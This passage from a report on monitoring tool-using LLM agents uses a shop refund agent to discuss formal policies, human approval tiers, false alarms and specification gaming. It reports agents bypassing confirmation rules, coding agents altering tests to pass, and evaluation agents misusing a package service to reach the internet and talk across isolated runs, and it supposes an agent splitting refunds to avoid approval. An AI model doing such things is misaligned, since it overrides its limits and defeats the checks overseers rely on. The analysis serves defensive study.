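Finally, the studies measured different things. Palumbo and colleagues reported ordinary success, and their benchmark misses some violations. In their audit, Sah and colleagues failed any run that contained even one invented identifier. FORGE's results would look worse under that audit, though nobody knows by how much. Running Sah and colleagues' two models with FORGE's rules, and the larger models with Sah and colleagues' checker, would distinguish between these explanations, but neither team did this.

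### How false alarms use up reviewers' time

So far each block has been correct, but a system that sends its alarms to people also sends the false ones. The replay study of MonPoly suggested using its general rules to select runs for human review. They caught about 70% of successful attacks and also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. Suppose the shop applies rules of this quality to 1,000 runs, of which 10 are harmful:

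| | Runs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Harmless | 990 | 290 | 700 |
| Total | 1,000 | 297 | 703 |

A reviewer has to read 297 runs to find seven harmful ones, or about 42 runs for each, and three other harmful runs never reach the reviewer. The alarm raises the chance that a run is harmful only from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 42. The reviewer is again like someone who answers approval prompts all day and finds almost all of them harmless.

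The result depends on how rare harm is. If 100 of the 1,000 runs were harmful, the same rules would flag 70 of them and 264 harmless ones, so about one alarm in five would be correct. Benchmarks usually contain many attacks, so alarms look far more reliable there than they would at the shop.

With 10 harmful runs, the shop would need to flag no more than seven of the 990 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, for half its alarms to be real. More specific rules help, because a missing approval for a $620 refund is a much stronger sign of trouble than a payment alone.

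### Decisions worth a person's time

People can review more effectively if each decision covers many actions, and Claude Code users reject whole plans far more often than single actions. At the shop, a manager could look over the list of orders and the total, then approve a plan to refund 200 customers for a recalled kettle. The monitor would then check that each payment matches the plan.

A change to the policy has an even larger effect. If someone raises the refund limit to $5,000 by mistake, the monitor applies the error to every agent until somebody notices. It makes sense to have a second person approve each change after checking a list of last year's refunds that the new rule would have treated differently. People misread formal rules, as the next section discusses, so these refunds are probably easier to judge than the rule's text.

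Some actions should still require human approval. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers by their impact and whether anyone can undo them. The last column applies the tiers to the refund agent.

| Tier | Kind of action | What happens | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low risk and reversible | The agent acts alone | Add a note to an order |
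| Notify | Medium risk | The agent acts and an operator hears about it | Book a courier collection |
| Approve | High risk or irreversible | The agent waits for a person | Refund $620 |

AWS recommends writing the tiers as Cedar policies so that the gateway enforces them. An automatic filter should reject clear violations first and leave the ambiguous cases to people. If a reviewer doesn't answer in time, the request should go to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default, which for a refund means not paying it. The system should also record who made each decision, when and why.

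The third tier is too broad if taken literally. The shop can't take back a $12 refund or an email, so both are irreversible and would need approval. The shop also has to weigh the stakes, as it does with the $500 limit in rule 1.

The shop can also move an action to a lower tier by making it reversible. If the shop holds refunds until five o'clock, a clerk can cancel a bad one before then, so fewer refunds need approval in advance.

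A narrower top tier gives reviewers more time for each case. If only one action in 200 needed approval, the shop's 100 agents would send 30 requests an hour instead of 600, and two reviewers could spend four minutes on each. AWS wants each request to include the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the steps so far. The reviewer should see the reasoning last, because a persuasive explanation can mislead.

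### Random audits and exceptions

The shop can't rely on alarms alone, because they detect only what somebody has written a rule for. No rule flags the $480 refund to a customer who has already received a free replacement. A person who reads randomly chosen runs might notice it. If a share p of all runs is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n runs contains at least one harmful run is

`1 − (1 − p)ⁿ`

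If one run in 100 is harmful, a sample of 300 will contain at least one harmful run about 95% of the time. So if the auditors read 300 runs and find nothing, the shop can be fairly confident that less than 1% of runs are harmful, provided the auditors can recognise harm when they see it.

Reading 297 random runs would turn up about three harmful ones, compared with seven among the 297 flagged runs. But the random sample can also reveal kinds of harm that the rules miss, and it lets the shop estimate how often harm occurs. The shop needs to read both flagged and random runs, though it can read fewer random ones if it accepts a less precise estimate.

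People have to judge exceptions because the policy may be wrong for a particular case. The courier needs the customer's address to process the damage claim, but the stricter version of rule 3 blocks any mail to the courier that may contain customer data. A clerk could send the address by hand and leave out the customer's past orders. If the shop lets the clerk override the monitor instead, the permission should cover only that message to that recipient, since a general permission would exempt all later mail to the courier from the rule.

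If the clerk makes the same exception every week, the shop should change the rule. For example, a new tool could send the courier only the name, address and order number. The clerk would then decide once for all such claims, and the agent could handle them alone.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Some companies will also have to meet legal requirements for human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A shop's refund agent probably isn't one of them. People must be able to oversee these high-risk systems effectively while they are in use. They must be able to understand a system's limits, notice abnormal behavior and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

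These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Automated checks alone can't satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act, because it requires oversight by natural persons. A person doesn't generally have to approve every action, but the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. For remote biometric identification, in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

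The Act's introductory recitals also call, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the system can't override, and a monitor fits that description fairly well. A company could therefore plausibly comply by combining a monitor with trained staff who see its blocks and alarms and can reverse the agent's decisions or stop the agent. The duties don't apply yet, so no court has tested this reading.

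Approval prompts don't guarantee compliance, since Article 14 requires effective oversight. A company that has one clerk answer hundreds of prompts an hour would have a person reviewing the agent's actions, but it might struggle to defend that review as effective, given that paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw.

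## How does a rule in plain language become a formal one, and what gets lost?

The shop's first rule is "Refunds above $500 need a manager's approval." The temporal logic formula for it applied the limit to each payment separately and accepted any earlier approval from any manager. The rule doesn't specify either point, so whoever wrote the formula had to choose.

### Three formulas that fit the same words

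Suppose the shop also sells to cafés, and each café has its own account manager. Here are three other versions of the rule, each starting with "ALWAYS, for every order o and amount m". In them, `total(o)` is the sum of refunds on order o so far, including the current one.

```
A. The limit applies to the whole order:
   refund(o, m) and total(o) > 500  →  ONCE approved(o)

B. Only the customer's own manager can approve:
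   refund(o, m) and m > 500  →  ONCE approved_by(o, manager_of(o))

C. An approval expires after 24 hours:
   refund(o, m) and m > 500  →  ONCE[0,24h] approved(o)
```

Now an auditor runs all three over one finished log. The customer is a café whose account manager is Ortiz. Bell manages other accounts.

| Time | What happens | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:00 | Bell approves a refund on order 5120 | – | – | – |
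| Monday 10:00 | Agent refunds $620 on order 5120 | Obeys | **Breaks** | Obeys |
| Monday 11:00 | Ortiz approves a refund on order 5121 | – | – | – |
| Wednesday 12:00 | Agent refunds $700 on order 5121 | Obeys | Obeys | **Breaks** |
| Wednesday 13:00 | Agent refunds $300 on order 5122 | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys |
| Wednesday 14:00 | Agent refunds $300 on order 5122 | **Breaks** | Obeys | Obeys |

Versions A, B and C each flag exactly one payment as a violation, but each flags a different one. The original formula flags none. A dashboard that showed only the number of violations would make the three versions look identical.

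The three choices are independent, so they give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules. Two more yes-or-no questions, whether an approval covers a second refund and whether it covers a larger amount than the manager agreed to, raise the number to 32. The shop's managers may not have an answer ready for every question, because nobody has asked them before. One benefit of writing a rule formally is that they have to answer.

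Programmers have the same problem when they ask a language model for code. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one 2 or deleting both. A typical model keeps one and doesn't mention the other reading.

### What happens if the rule stays in plain language

Instead of writing a formula, the shop could put the seven words in the agent's instructions and let the model interpret them. The agent then still has to make the same choices during each run, possibly differently each time.

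*No Attack Required* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this goes wrong. The researchers took 402 skills, packages like those that VIGIL checked, from the public marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. The skills' documentation contains safety rules in ordinary prose, which the paper calls guardrails. The researchers used fuzzing, which tests software with many automatically generated inputs. Here the inputs were requests that an honest user might make, and the agent ran in a sandbox where its actions could do no damage. In 120 skills (29.9%), at least one request led the agent to break a rule.

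One of these skills manages documents in the online service Coda. Its rules require "explicit user confirmation in interactive mode" before the agent deletes anything. When a user asked the agent to delete a document, the agent decided that "interactive mode" didn't apply to an autonomous program, and it deleted the document using an option that suppresses the confirmation. A separate language model had rated the skill's guardrails as well written and clear, so a reviewer who checked only the wording would probably have approved them.

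The phrase has a definite meaning for a person typing commands, but nobody had defined it for an agent. Other rules failed because they described a mechanism that didn't exist. For example, the same skill allows publishing only through a command with a special confirmation flag. The agent tried that command, found that the software didn't have it, and published the document with a direct web request instead.

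Li, Wen and colleagues ran each request three times and combined the traces, so the 29.9% is the share of skills that can fail, and individual requests may fail far less often. Some of the test messages were also deliberately loose forms of consent, such as "whatever, just go ahead". A person would read that as agreement, but it didn't match the words the skill required. An agent that acts on such a reply breaks the rule but may still do what the user wanted. A language model also turned the guardrails into checks and labelled the events in the traces, so the study depended on the same kind of translation the shop is trying to get right.

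### How well language models translate

A formula is well formed if it follows the grammar of its language, and correct if it also means what its author intended. Software can check whether a formula is well formed and return an error message if it isn't, so a language model can keep trying until it passes. This check doesn't catch a well-formed formula that means the wrong thing. Versions A, B and C are all well formed, but at most one of them means what the shop intended.

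*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known measurement of this difference. The researchers gave language models descriptions of small planning puzzles and asked them to translate each one into PDDL, the planning language in which the shop could describe its refund process. The three kinds of puzzle involved a robot hand stacking blocks, a robot carrying balls between rooms, and robots painting floor tiles. Each translation had to state the starting state and the goal, while the researchers supplied the possible actions.

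Without any special training, GPT-4o produced files that a program could read in 96.1% of cases. In 94.4%, a plan existed that reached the stated goal, but only 24.8% correctly described the puzzle in the text. The best score was 34.2%, from Gemma 2 27B, an openly available model that the researchers had trained on examples of the task. Dantas and colleagues summarise these scores, from two 2024 models on one benchmark, as "24.8 % to 34.2 %", which could be mistaken for a range across many systems.

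The gap between 94.4% and 24.8% shows that a working plan is weak evidence of a correct translation. If the text asks for a tower of three blocks and the model writes down a goal of two, a planner will build the smaller tower. Zuo and colleagues therefore compared each translation with a correct one. This is hard because the same goal can have many correct descriptions. For example, "Block 1 is on block 2 and block 2 is on the table" may already imply that nothing else is under block 1. Their program first adds everything that a goal implies, then tests whether the two descriptions match.

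Many of the errors came from models declaring types of object, such as "ball" or "room", that these versions of the puzzles don't use, probably because the versions in their training data do. Accuracy rose a lot when the researchers ignored those declarations. So 24.8% probably overstates how often GPT-4o misunderstood the text, although the files would still have given a planner the wrong input.

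The figures are also weak evidence about the models of 2026, which are far more capable, and about policies, since a puzzle's start and goal are not rules about what an agent may do. There is little newer evidence. Dantas and colleagues report that leading models write well-formed temporal logic more than 90% of the time, but that the formulas often miss the intended meaning. They found no study of open-ended tasks in which models got the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. In a test they cite, GPT-5 translated plans into formal models and then classified almost all of them correctly as obeying or breaking a rule. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was 96.3%, but nobody checked whether the formal models were right.

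The most relevant evidence for agent policies is the set of faulty rules that Yu and colleagues found among those a language model extracted from customer-service policies. But none of the structural checks that caught those faults would flag version A, B or C.

### Mutual entailment

It is easy to say what a perfect translation would achieve. Let I stand for the shop's intent and P for its policy, each understood as the set of traces that it accepts. The policy is right if each entails the other:

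`P ⊨ I   and   I ⊨ P`

The first half means that the shop accepts every trace the policy permits. It fails for the $480 refund to a customer who has already had a free replacement. The second half means that the policy permits every trace the shop accepts. It fails when the monitor stops the agent from giving the courier a delivery address. Checking only one half is almost useless, because a policy that forbids everything satisfies the first half and one that permits everything satisfies the second.

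A solver can check whether two formulas entail each other by searching for a trace that one accepts and the other rejects. Zuo and colleagues could make a similar comparison because they had a correct answer for every puzzle. The shop has no such answer, because its intent is not a formula. If a manager wrote the intent as a formula, someone would still have to check whether that formula matched the intent.

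*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that any system that generates policies should come with formal verification, so that the policies provably enforce the intended constraints. But a person still has to choose the right statement to prove, as with the proofs in *Tether*. Lahiri makes this point by calling the user the only oracle for a specification, where an oracle is a source of correct answers in software testing.

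Even this criterion may be too optimistic, because it depends on the shop's intent already being complete. If no one has considered whether an approval from Monday should cover a payment on Wednesday, neither answer is the correct translation until somebody decides.

### Intent formalization as a research programme

Lahiri, of Microsoft Research, calls turning informal wishes into specifications that a program can check "intent formalization". He argues that it will determine whether AI makes software more reliable or only produces more of it, and he wants researchers and companies to treat it as a priority in its own right.

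His proposal allows specifications to be partial or complete. Single tests, each of which gives an input and the expected output, take the least effort. Next come conditions that software checks while it runs, then logical specifications that a verifier can prove for all inputs. The most effort goes into a specification so complete that a program can generate the code from it. People can focus their effort where a misunderstanding is likely or would be harmful. For the shop, this might mean settling the three questions about rule 1 before anyone tries to define a customer record.

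There is some evidence that language models can help. Conditions that language models wrote from plain descriptions caught only one in eight of several hundred real bugs in large Java projects, but these included some that an older automatic method had missed. Lahiri says that most of the early research has used benchmark problems. He lists scaling beyond them as an open problem, along with keeping specifications up to date as software changes and measuring whether a specification is any good.

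### Checking the policy against the document

A natural first check is for a person or a second language model to compare the formal policy with the written one, sentence by sentence. This means looking for sentences in the document that have no matching formula (a coverage check) and for formulas, or parts of them, that nothing in the document supports (a faithfulness check).

The coverage check would catch the mistake if the translator forgot rule 3, and the faithfulness check should catch it if they typed 5000 instead of 500. These checks help much less with ambiguity, because the original formula and version A both cover rule 1 and contradict nothing in it. A strict reviewer might object to version C because the 24-hour limit isn't in the document, but neither is a statement that approvals last forever.

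### Testing it on traces

The shop can also collect traces that it has already judged and check whether the policy gives the same verdicts. Lahiri describes a way to score specifications like this, even before any code exists. The specification should accept every correct example, and its score is the share of examples it rejects once they have been altered to be wrong. To create wrong examples, the shop could take a good refund and remove the approval, change the card, or move the payment before the manager's answer.

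In one example, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong". Yet a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because the specification never requires the common elements to be in the result. The automatic scoring revealed this flaw and, across the whole evaluation, also revealed three specifications that people had mislabelled and two with copying errors they had overlooked.

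Test traces can reveal a difference between two versions of a rule only if they include a case where the versions disagree. If no order last year had more than one refund, the original rule and version A give the same verdict on every refund in that year's log. They would first disagree when somebody, perhaps a thief, asked for $300 twice on the same order.

### Translating it back into words

Another remedy is to have a language model translate the formula back into English, so that the rule's author can check it against what they meant. Managers then don't have to read temporal logic, and they would see if the formula mistakenly required approval for refunds *below* $500.

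Translating a formula back into English can reintroduce the ambiguity. "Refunds above $500 need a manager's approval" fairly summarizes the original formula and all three alternatives. A longer sentence, such as "each single payment above $500 needs an approval, at any earlier time, from any manager", distinguishes them. But the translator has to know which details matter, and a model that missed an ambiguity when writing the formula may miss it again when translating the formula back.

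### Asking about the cases that differ

The most promising remedy turns the ambiguity into questions. A language model writes several candidate formulas, and a program looks for a trace on which they disagree. The author then says what should happen in that case. For the eight versions of rule 1, three questions are enough:

1. The agent pays two $300 refunds on one order without approval. Is that allowed?
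2. Bell approves a $620 refund for a customer of Ortiz. May the agent pay it?
3. Ortiz approved a refund on Monday. May the agent still pay it on Wednesday?

The managers don't need to see a formula. Each answer removes half of the remaining candidates.

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, does this for code. It generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which their outputs differ and asks the user whether a given output is right. The user can answer yes, no or undefined. In a study of 15 professional developers, they judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it, and found the work less mentally demanding. The effect is large, but the study was small and used benchmark problems.

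*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) applies a similar idea to temporal logic on finite traces. The person only labels traces and answers questions in ordinary language, while the program works out the formula.

The questions can only distinguish between candidates that a person or model has proposed. If all eight versions leave out free replacements, they all give the same result for the $480 refund, so no question will cover it. The rule's author can also answer carelessly or change their mind. Dantas and colleagues report that systems that ask users to clarify a requirement before translating it reduce errors but don't remove them.

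Li, Wen and colleagues try to give the language model fewer chances to make mistakes by having it fill in four slots for each guardrail instead of writing the formal rule itself. The slots are the action that needs control, whether that action begins or ends the forbidden chain of events, the step that would make it acceptable, and any detail about the kind of action. A simple program then builds the rule from a template. For example, "Deletes require user confirmation" becomes a ban on any path from a user's request to a deletion unless it passes through a confirmation.

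People can inspect four slots more easily than a formula, but the templates can express only a few kinds of rule. They have no slot for who confirmed or how long ago, two of the three things the shop needs to settle.

### How well people read and write temporal logic

If the shop asks an expert to check the formula directly, the expert may misread it. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied how often people with some training misunderstand temporal logic. Two of the researchers had attended a talk where a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience seemed to notice.

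They ran four surveys over two years. In the first, 90 students in an applied logic course wrote and answered questions, which helped identify common misunderstandings. The other three tested for those misunderstandings among 57 students, 29 researchers who had used the logic before, and 11 students who explained their thinking aloud. Participants translated short English sentences into formulas and short formulas into English.

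| Participants | Wrong formula for an English sentence | Wrong English for a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

Writing formulas was harder than reading them, which is unfortunate because a policy author has to write. The most common writing error was to leave out an "always". For the shop's first rule, that gives

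```
for every order o and amount m:
refund(o, m) and m > 500  →  ONCE approved(o)
```

Without `ALWAYS`, the formal rule applies only to the first step of the trace, even though it looks complete. The refund agent first reads an order, so any run that starts this way passes, whatever the agent pays out later.

People often misread "until". About half of the 57 students and nine of the eleven in the last survey overlooked that "hold the refund until a manager decides" also requires the manager to decide at some point. Using English words for the operators doesn't fully prevent such errors, because people assume the words have their everyday meanings. The researchers renamed an operator called "after" to "next state" when they saw students misread it.

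Some apparent errors came from ambiguity in the English. The researchers used the phrase "Blue will turn on" to mean that the light is on now or later. Some students wrote a formula in which the light is off first and then comes on, a reading the researchers called reasonable.

### How well people judge whether a rule is good enough

A reviewer has to understand a formula and also decide whether obeying it would prevent harm. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, on this judgment. STL normally stands for signal temporal logic, a variant of temporal logic with numerical values and time limits.

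Participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a rule for the blue team's robots. They had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, at least one would lose, or no plan could obey the rule. Each participant judged 30 cases and earned more for correct answers.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 possible cases had a valid rule, so a participant who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

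People did tend towards that answer. They were usually right about valid rules, but wrong more often than right about rules that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, although a single losing plan is enough to make the rule unsafe. Someone who reviews the shop's policy by picturing only an ordinary refund would make the same mistake.

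Experience with formal methods helped a little, but the 13 participants who reported it were very confident whether they were right or wrong. The researchers presented the rules as formulas, indented English text and decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no measurable difference to their accuracy. This is a problem for the plan of translating formulas back into words, since clearer notation doesn't help much if the hard part is imagining everything a rule permits.

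The game was unfamiliar to everyone, and working out every route a robot could take is probably harder than checking a refund rule. So the 45% shouldn't be used as an estimate for policy reviewers. The researchers also searched the literature and found 25 papers that claimed formal specifications are easy for people to interpret. None had tested this on anyone except its own authors.

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. People with no training in logic used an interface called ASQ-IT to describe an agent's behaviour among other cars, and the software turned their choices into temporal logic. They were good at building and interpreting these queries, though some confused "the agent is behind a car" with "a car is behind the agent", and some ignored additional conditions. Writing a query to find examples of one behaviour is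 also easier than judging whether a rule excludes every bad one.

### Reviewing a policy is also oversight

A person has to approve the policy and may do so too readily, as with approval prompts. Careful review is easier with a policy, because no agent is waiting and several people can check the same rule. This advantage shrinks if a language model writes a new policy for every task, as in Progent, because anyone reviewing each one would soon have a backlog again.

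Siu and colleagues suggest ways to make such reviews easier, though they haven't tested them. One is to show several rules and ask which is right, so that reviewers can't simply say yes. Another is to show each rule with examples of behaviour it permits. The shop could do both by giving its managers the café's log with the verdict columns hidden and asking which payments the monitor should have stopped. It would then reveal which version of the rule matches their answers.

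## What can go wrong when the policy is followed exactly?

Suppose the shop's formulas match its written rules, every action passes through the monitor, and the monitor receives true facts. The guarantee then holds, and no action that the policy forbids takes effect. The shop can still lose money, because any policy is an incomplete model of what people want.

### The split refund

A customer's $900 dining table arrives scratched, and she wants her money back. Rule 1 requires a manager's approval for refunds above $500, but the managers have gone home. The agent refunds her $450, then another $450 a minute later. Neither refund is above $500, so the monitor allows both.

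The translation into logic is correct. The managers had confirmed that the limit applied to each payment, because their clerks had always worked that way and had never split a refund into two payments.

Under the version of rule 1 that applies the limit to the whole order, the monitor blocks the second $450 refund because it would bring the total to $900. But a thief can order two $450 chairs separately and claim that both arrived broken, and neither order passes the limit. The limit can also delay small refunds. Suppose a café keeps one order open all year for its cups and gets a few dollars back for each breakage. Once those refunds reach $498, the $6 refund for the next broken cup has to wait for a manager.

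The shop can keep repairing the rule:

| The $500 limit applies to | Harmful case it still allows | Legitimate case it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Each payment | One $900 refund in two halves | A $620 refund for a machine that plainly arrived broken |
| Each order | False claims on two $450 orders | A $6 cup on the café's yearly order |
| Each customer | A thief with two accounts | A café with ten branches and one account |
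| Each customer in any 30 days | The second half on day 31 | Two $300 coats returned after Christmas |

Some of these versions are clearly better than the original, and the shop should probably adopt one, but no limit on amounts can fully solve the problem. A customer who returns two $450 chairs from one order, a week apart, is owed two refunds of $450, and those payments look much like one refund split in two. The difference is the reason for the payments, which isn't part of the rule.

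### Four faults

The simplest fault is a missing rule. None of the shop's rules mentions replacements, so the monitor allows the $480 refund to a customer who has already received a free replacement. The five general rules in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* also had gaps. Of the 483 attacks in the STAC collection, 136 ended in an action that none of the rules covered, such as editing a spam filter or changing a calendar entry. Adding a rule is easy once somebody has seen the case. Palumbo and colleagues exclude such gaps from FORGE's guarantee, which holds only if the policy faithfully represents what the user wants.

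Other rules test a stand-in for what people care about. The shop wrote rule 1 so that a manager would consider each large claim and agree with it, but a click made out of habit also satisfies the rule. Similarly, "original card" usually identifies the person who paid, but not if the customer borrowed a friend's card and has since paid the friend back. The shop can choose better stand-ins, such as requiring the manager to enter a reason, but the monitor still can't check whether the manager meant it.

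Some harm comes from the meaning of free text. Suppose the agent writes to the owner of the cracked espresso machine that she can keep using it until the new one arrives. The email goes to the right person and contains nobody's record, but following its advice could give her an electric shock. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* classifies policies about meaning as "content-semantic" and beyond what rules about a trace's structure can enforce. The paper's rules flagged 71 of 301 unsafe records in the R-Judge collection (23.6%) and 44 of 270 safe ones (16.3%). Most of the unsafe records involved privacy leaks, misinformation or bad advice. More specific rules might have caught some of the leaks, but it is hard to see how they would detect bad advice.

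Finally, what people want can depend on the situation, or they may not have decided yet. If the maker recalls the espresso machine as a fire risk, the managers may want the agent to refund every buyer immediately, even though they normally want to see any refund above $500. Suppose instead that a widow returns a machine her husband bought with a card the bank has since closed. Rule 2 allows refunds only to that card. The shop may not have decided where the money should go in such a case until her letter arrives, so no earlier version of the policy could have included that decision.

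### Why an agent may find the gaps

*Specification gaming* is behaviour that satisfies the letter of an instruction or the formula for a score but defeats its purpose. An agent doesn't need to be hostile to do this. Suppose it chooses, from the set A(P) of actions that the policy P allows, the one with the highest score G:

`choose a in A(P) so that G(a) is as high as possible`

Suppose the policy allows 1,000 ways of handling the $900 claim, and the shop would object only to splitting the refund. An agent that picked at random would split about one such refund in a thousand. But if G rewards speed and a manager takes hours to answer, an agent that reliably finds the best-scoring way will split every such refund.

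The gaps are also likely to be attractive, because people usually write a rule to stop something tempting, and actions that only just avoid the rule often bring the same benefit. For example, splitting a $900 refund into two halves avoids the wait for a manager's approval, just as breaking the rule would.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, call an AI system "weakly strategic" when its stated goal differs from what people value and it pursues that goal even at their expense. A system doesn't need futuristic abilities to be weakly strategic. In their example, OpenAI rewarded a system with points in a boat-racing game, and it scored highly by circling around targets without ever finishing the race.

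In 2025, evaluators reported similar behavior in language-model coding agents, which passed tests by changing the tests or by writing code that fitted only the expected answers. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began with a permitted service. OpenAI had restricted its agents' direct network connections but let them fetch software packages through a shared service. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the agents used that service to send arbitrary requests to the internet and to communicate between runs that were meant to be isolated. They did this while pursuing their evaluation tasks, with no outside attacker directing them.

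That incident shows agents using access granted for one purpose to do something else that helped with their task. It isn't a clear example of exact compliance, because the paper attributes it partly to incomplete mediation and OpenAI had switched off some of the models' own safeguards for the tests. None of this evidence shows how often an agent under a well-enforced policy would choose a permitted but unwanted action. A refund agent might well recognise that splitting a payment evades the rule, and wait for a manager.

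The shop can reduce the incentive for the split. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom on jobs that are only partly measurable. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, scoring the shop's agent on claims closed per hour strengthens its incentive to avoid managers. A weaker speed target might reduce output somewhat but improve the agent's other work.

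### Smith's argument about models

The argument that a provably correct program can still do the wrong thing is much older than these agents. Smith (1985) made it in *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York.

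Smith distinguishes a program's relationship to a model of the world from that model's relationship to the world itself. A proof of correctness covers only the first, because engineers write both the program and its specification in terms of the model. Proving the Thule software correct would probably not have helped, because its designers hadn't thought of the moon when they built the model.

He illustrates this with a program that splits a number into factors. Its specification is

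`given C, produce A and B such that A × B = C`

A programmer proves that the program meets this specification, then enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, but the program returns 1 and 14. If the programmer adds a rule that neither factor may be 1, the program could still return −1 and −14. As with the split refund, each fix rules out the last unwanted answer but still allows another.

A specification can also exclude things people want. Smith imagines a refrigerator contract that specifies temperature, power use, price and volume. A good refrigerator would fail the temperature requirement if a customer put a running toaster inside. Yet a refrigerator that shoots projectiles when someone opens the door could meet every requirement.

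Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency", since a proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree. He still thought the proofs were useful, partly because people find flaws in their model while trying to write a proof.

Some of the paper is out of date. In 1985, the most advanced proofs covered programs of up to several hundred lines, and Smith could say that computer programs had no common sense. Engineers have since verified a whole operating-system kernel, and language models have at least some common sense. But Smith's argument about models depends on neither point, and it applies directly to the shop. A proof about the monitor relates its verdicts to the three rules, but it doesn't cover the real bank account that the customer's second $450 comes out of.

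### The dispute over program verification

The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988), arguing that no proof can guarantee how a program will perform, even in theory. People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is a physical process, and only experience can establish what it will do.

The article caused an uproar. Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) called it a parody of their field in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification*. They said verification had never been meant to give an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer replied that verification was not useless, but that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance. By then, the two sides seem to have disagreed less than their language suggests.

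The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson seems right that Fetzer's argument works only against somebody who would give up testing altogether. *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) points out that physicists also prove theorems about simplified models and use them to make good predictions. The developers of seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, still test it, including to confirm that its interface is what people intended.

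For the shop, Fetzer's objection means that the monitor's computer could overheat or a chip could fail. This section assumes neither happens, and the split refund still goes through, so Smith's objection matters more here.

Every program meets a specification that is logically equivalent to "true", and the proof takes one step. Ladkin (2019) uses this extreme case in *Fetzer*, a mailing-list post replying to Fetzer, to show that people can verify real programs. The case also shows that a proof may be worth little, since a shop whose policy permits everything could prove that its agent never breaks the policy.

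Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter against Fetzer, later wrote in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If she is right, a proof that a program meets its requirements doesn't address the cause of most software accidents.

### Incomplete contracts

Lawyers and economists have studied the same problem in contracts between people. A complete contract would specify what each side must do in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise looks complete, but the parties probably didn't mean to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

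They list reasons why contracts have gaps and argue that the goals people give to AI systems have gaps for similar reasons. Several of them apply to the shop's policy:

| Why people leave a gap | Example at the shop |
|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the case | A refund after a free replacement |
| Writing the terms would cost too much | A separate refund limit for every product |
| Nobody could verify the condition | Whether a manager really considered the claim |
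| They expect to know more later | How to handle refunds during a recall |
| They expect an outsider to decide | Who is entitled to a dead customer's refund |

A gap in a policy is accidental only if nobody thought of it. Other gaps can be sensible choices, so a short policy isn't necessarily careless.

Contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and custom fill many of them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes with a person who is paid to do the same job. If a vase stands in the way, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't cover vases. The person's contract doesn't cover vases either, but the person walks around the vase because breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed.

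They conjecture that any robust solution for AI will also have to draw on norms from outside the stated goal, and they don't think developers can supply those norms as a fixed list. For example, if the boxes contain equipment that injured patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred to them.

A clerk who split a $900 refund to avoid needing a manager's approval would be in trouble at most shops, even without a rule against it. The monitor enforces only the written rules. The language model behind the agent probably encodes many unwritten rules too, but the monitor's guarantee can't depend on them, because the guarantee has to hold whatever the model does.

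### Does checking the policy lead to an infinite regress?

To check whether a policy matches what people want, somebody has to state what they want. That statement may also be wrong, so it needs checking against another statement, and so on.

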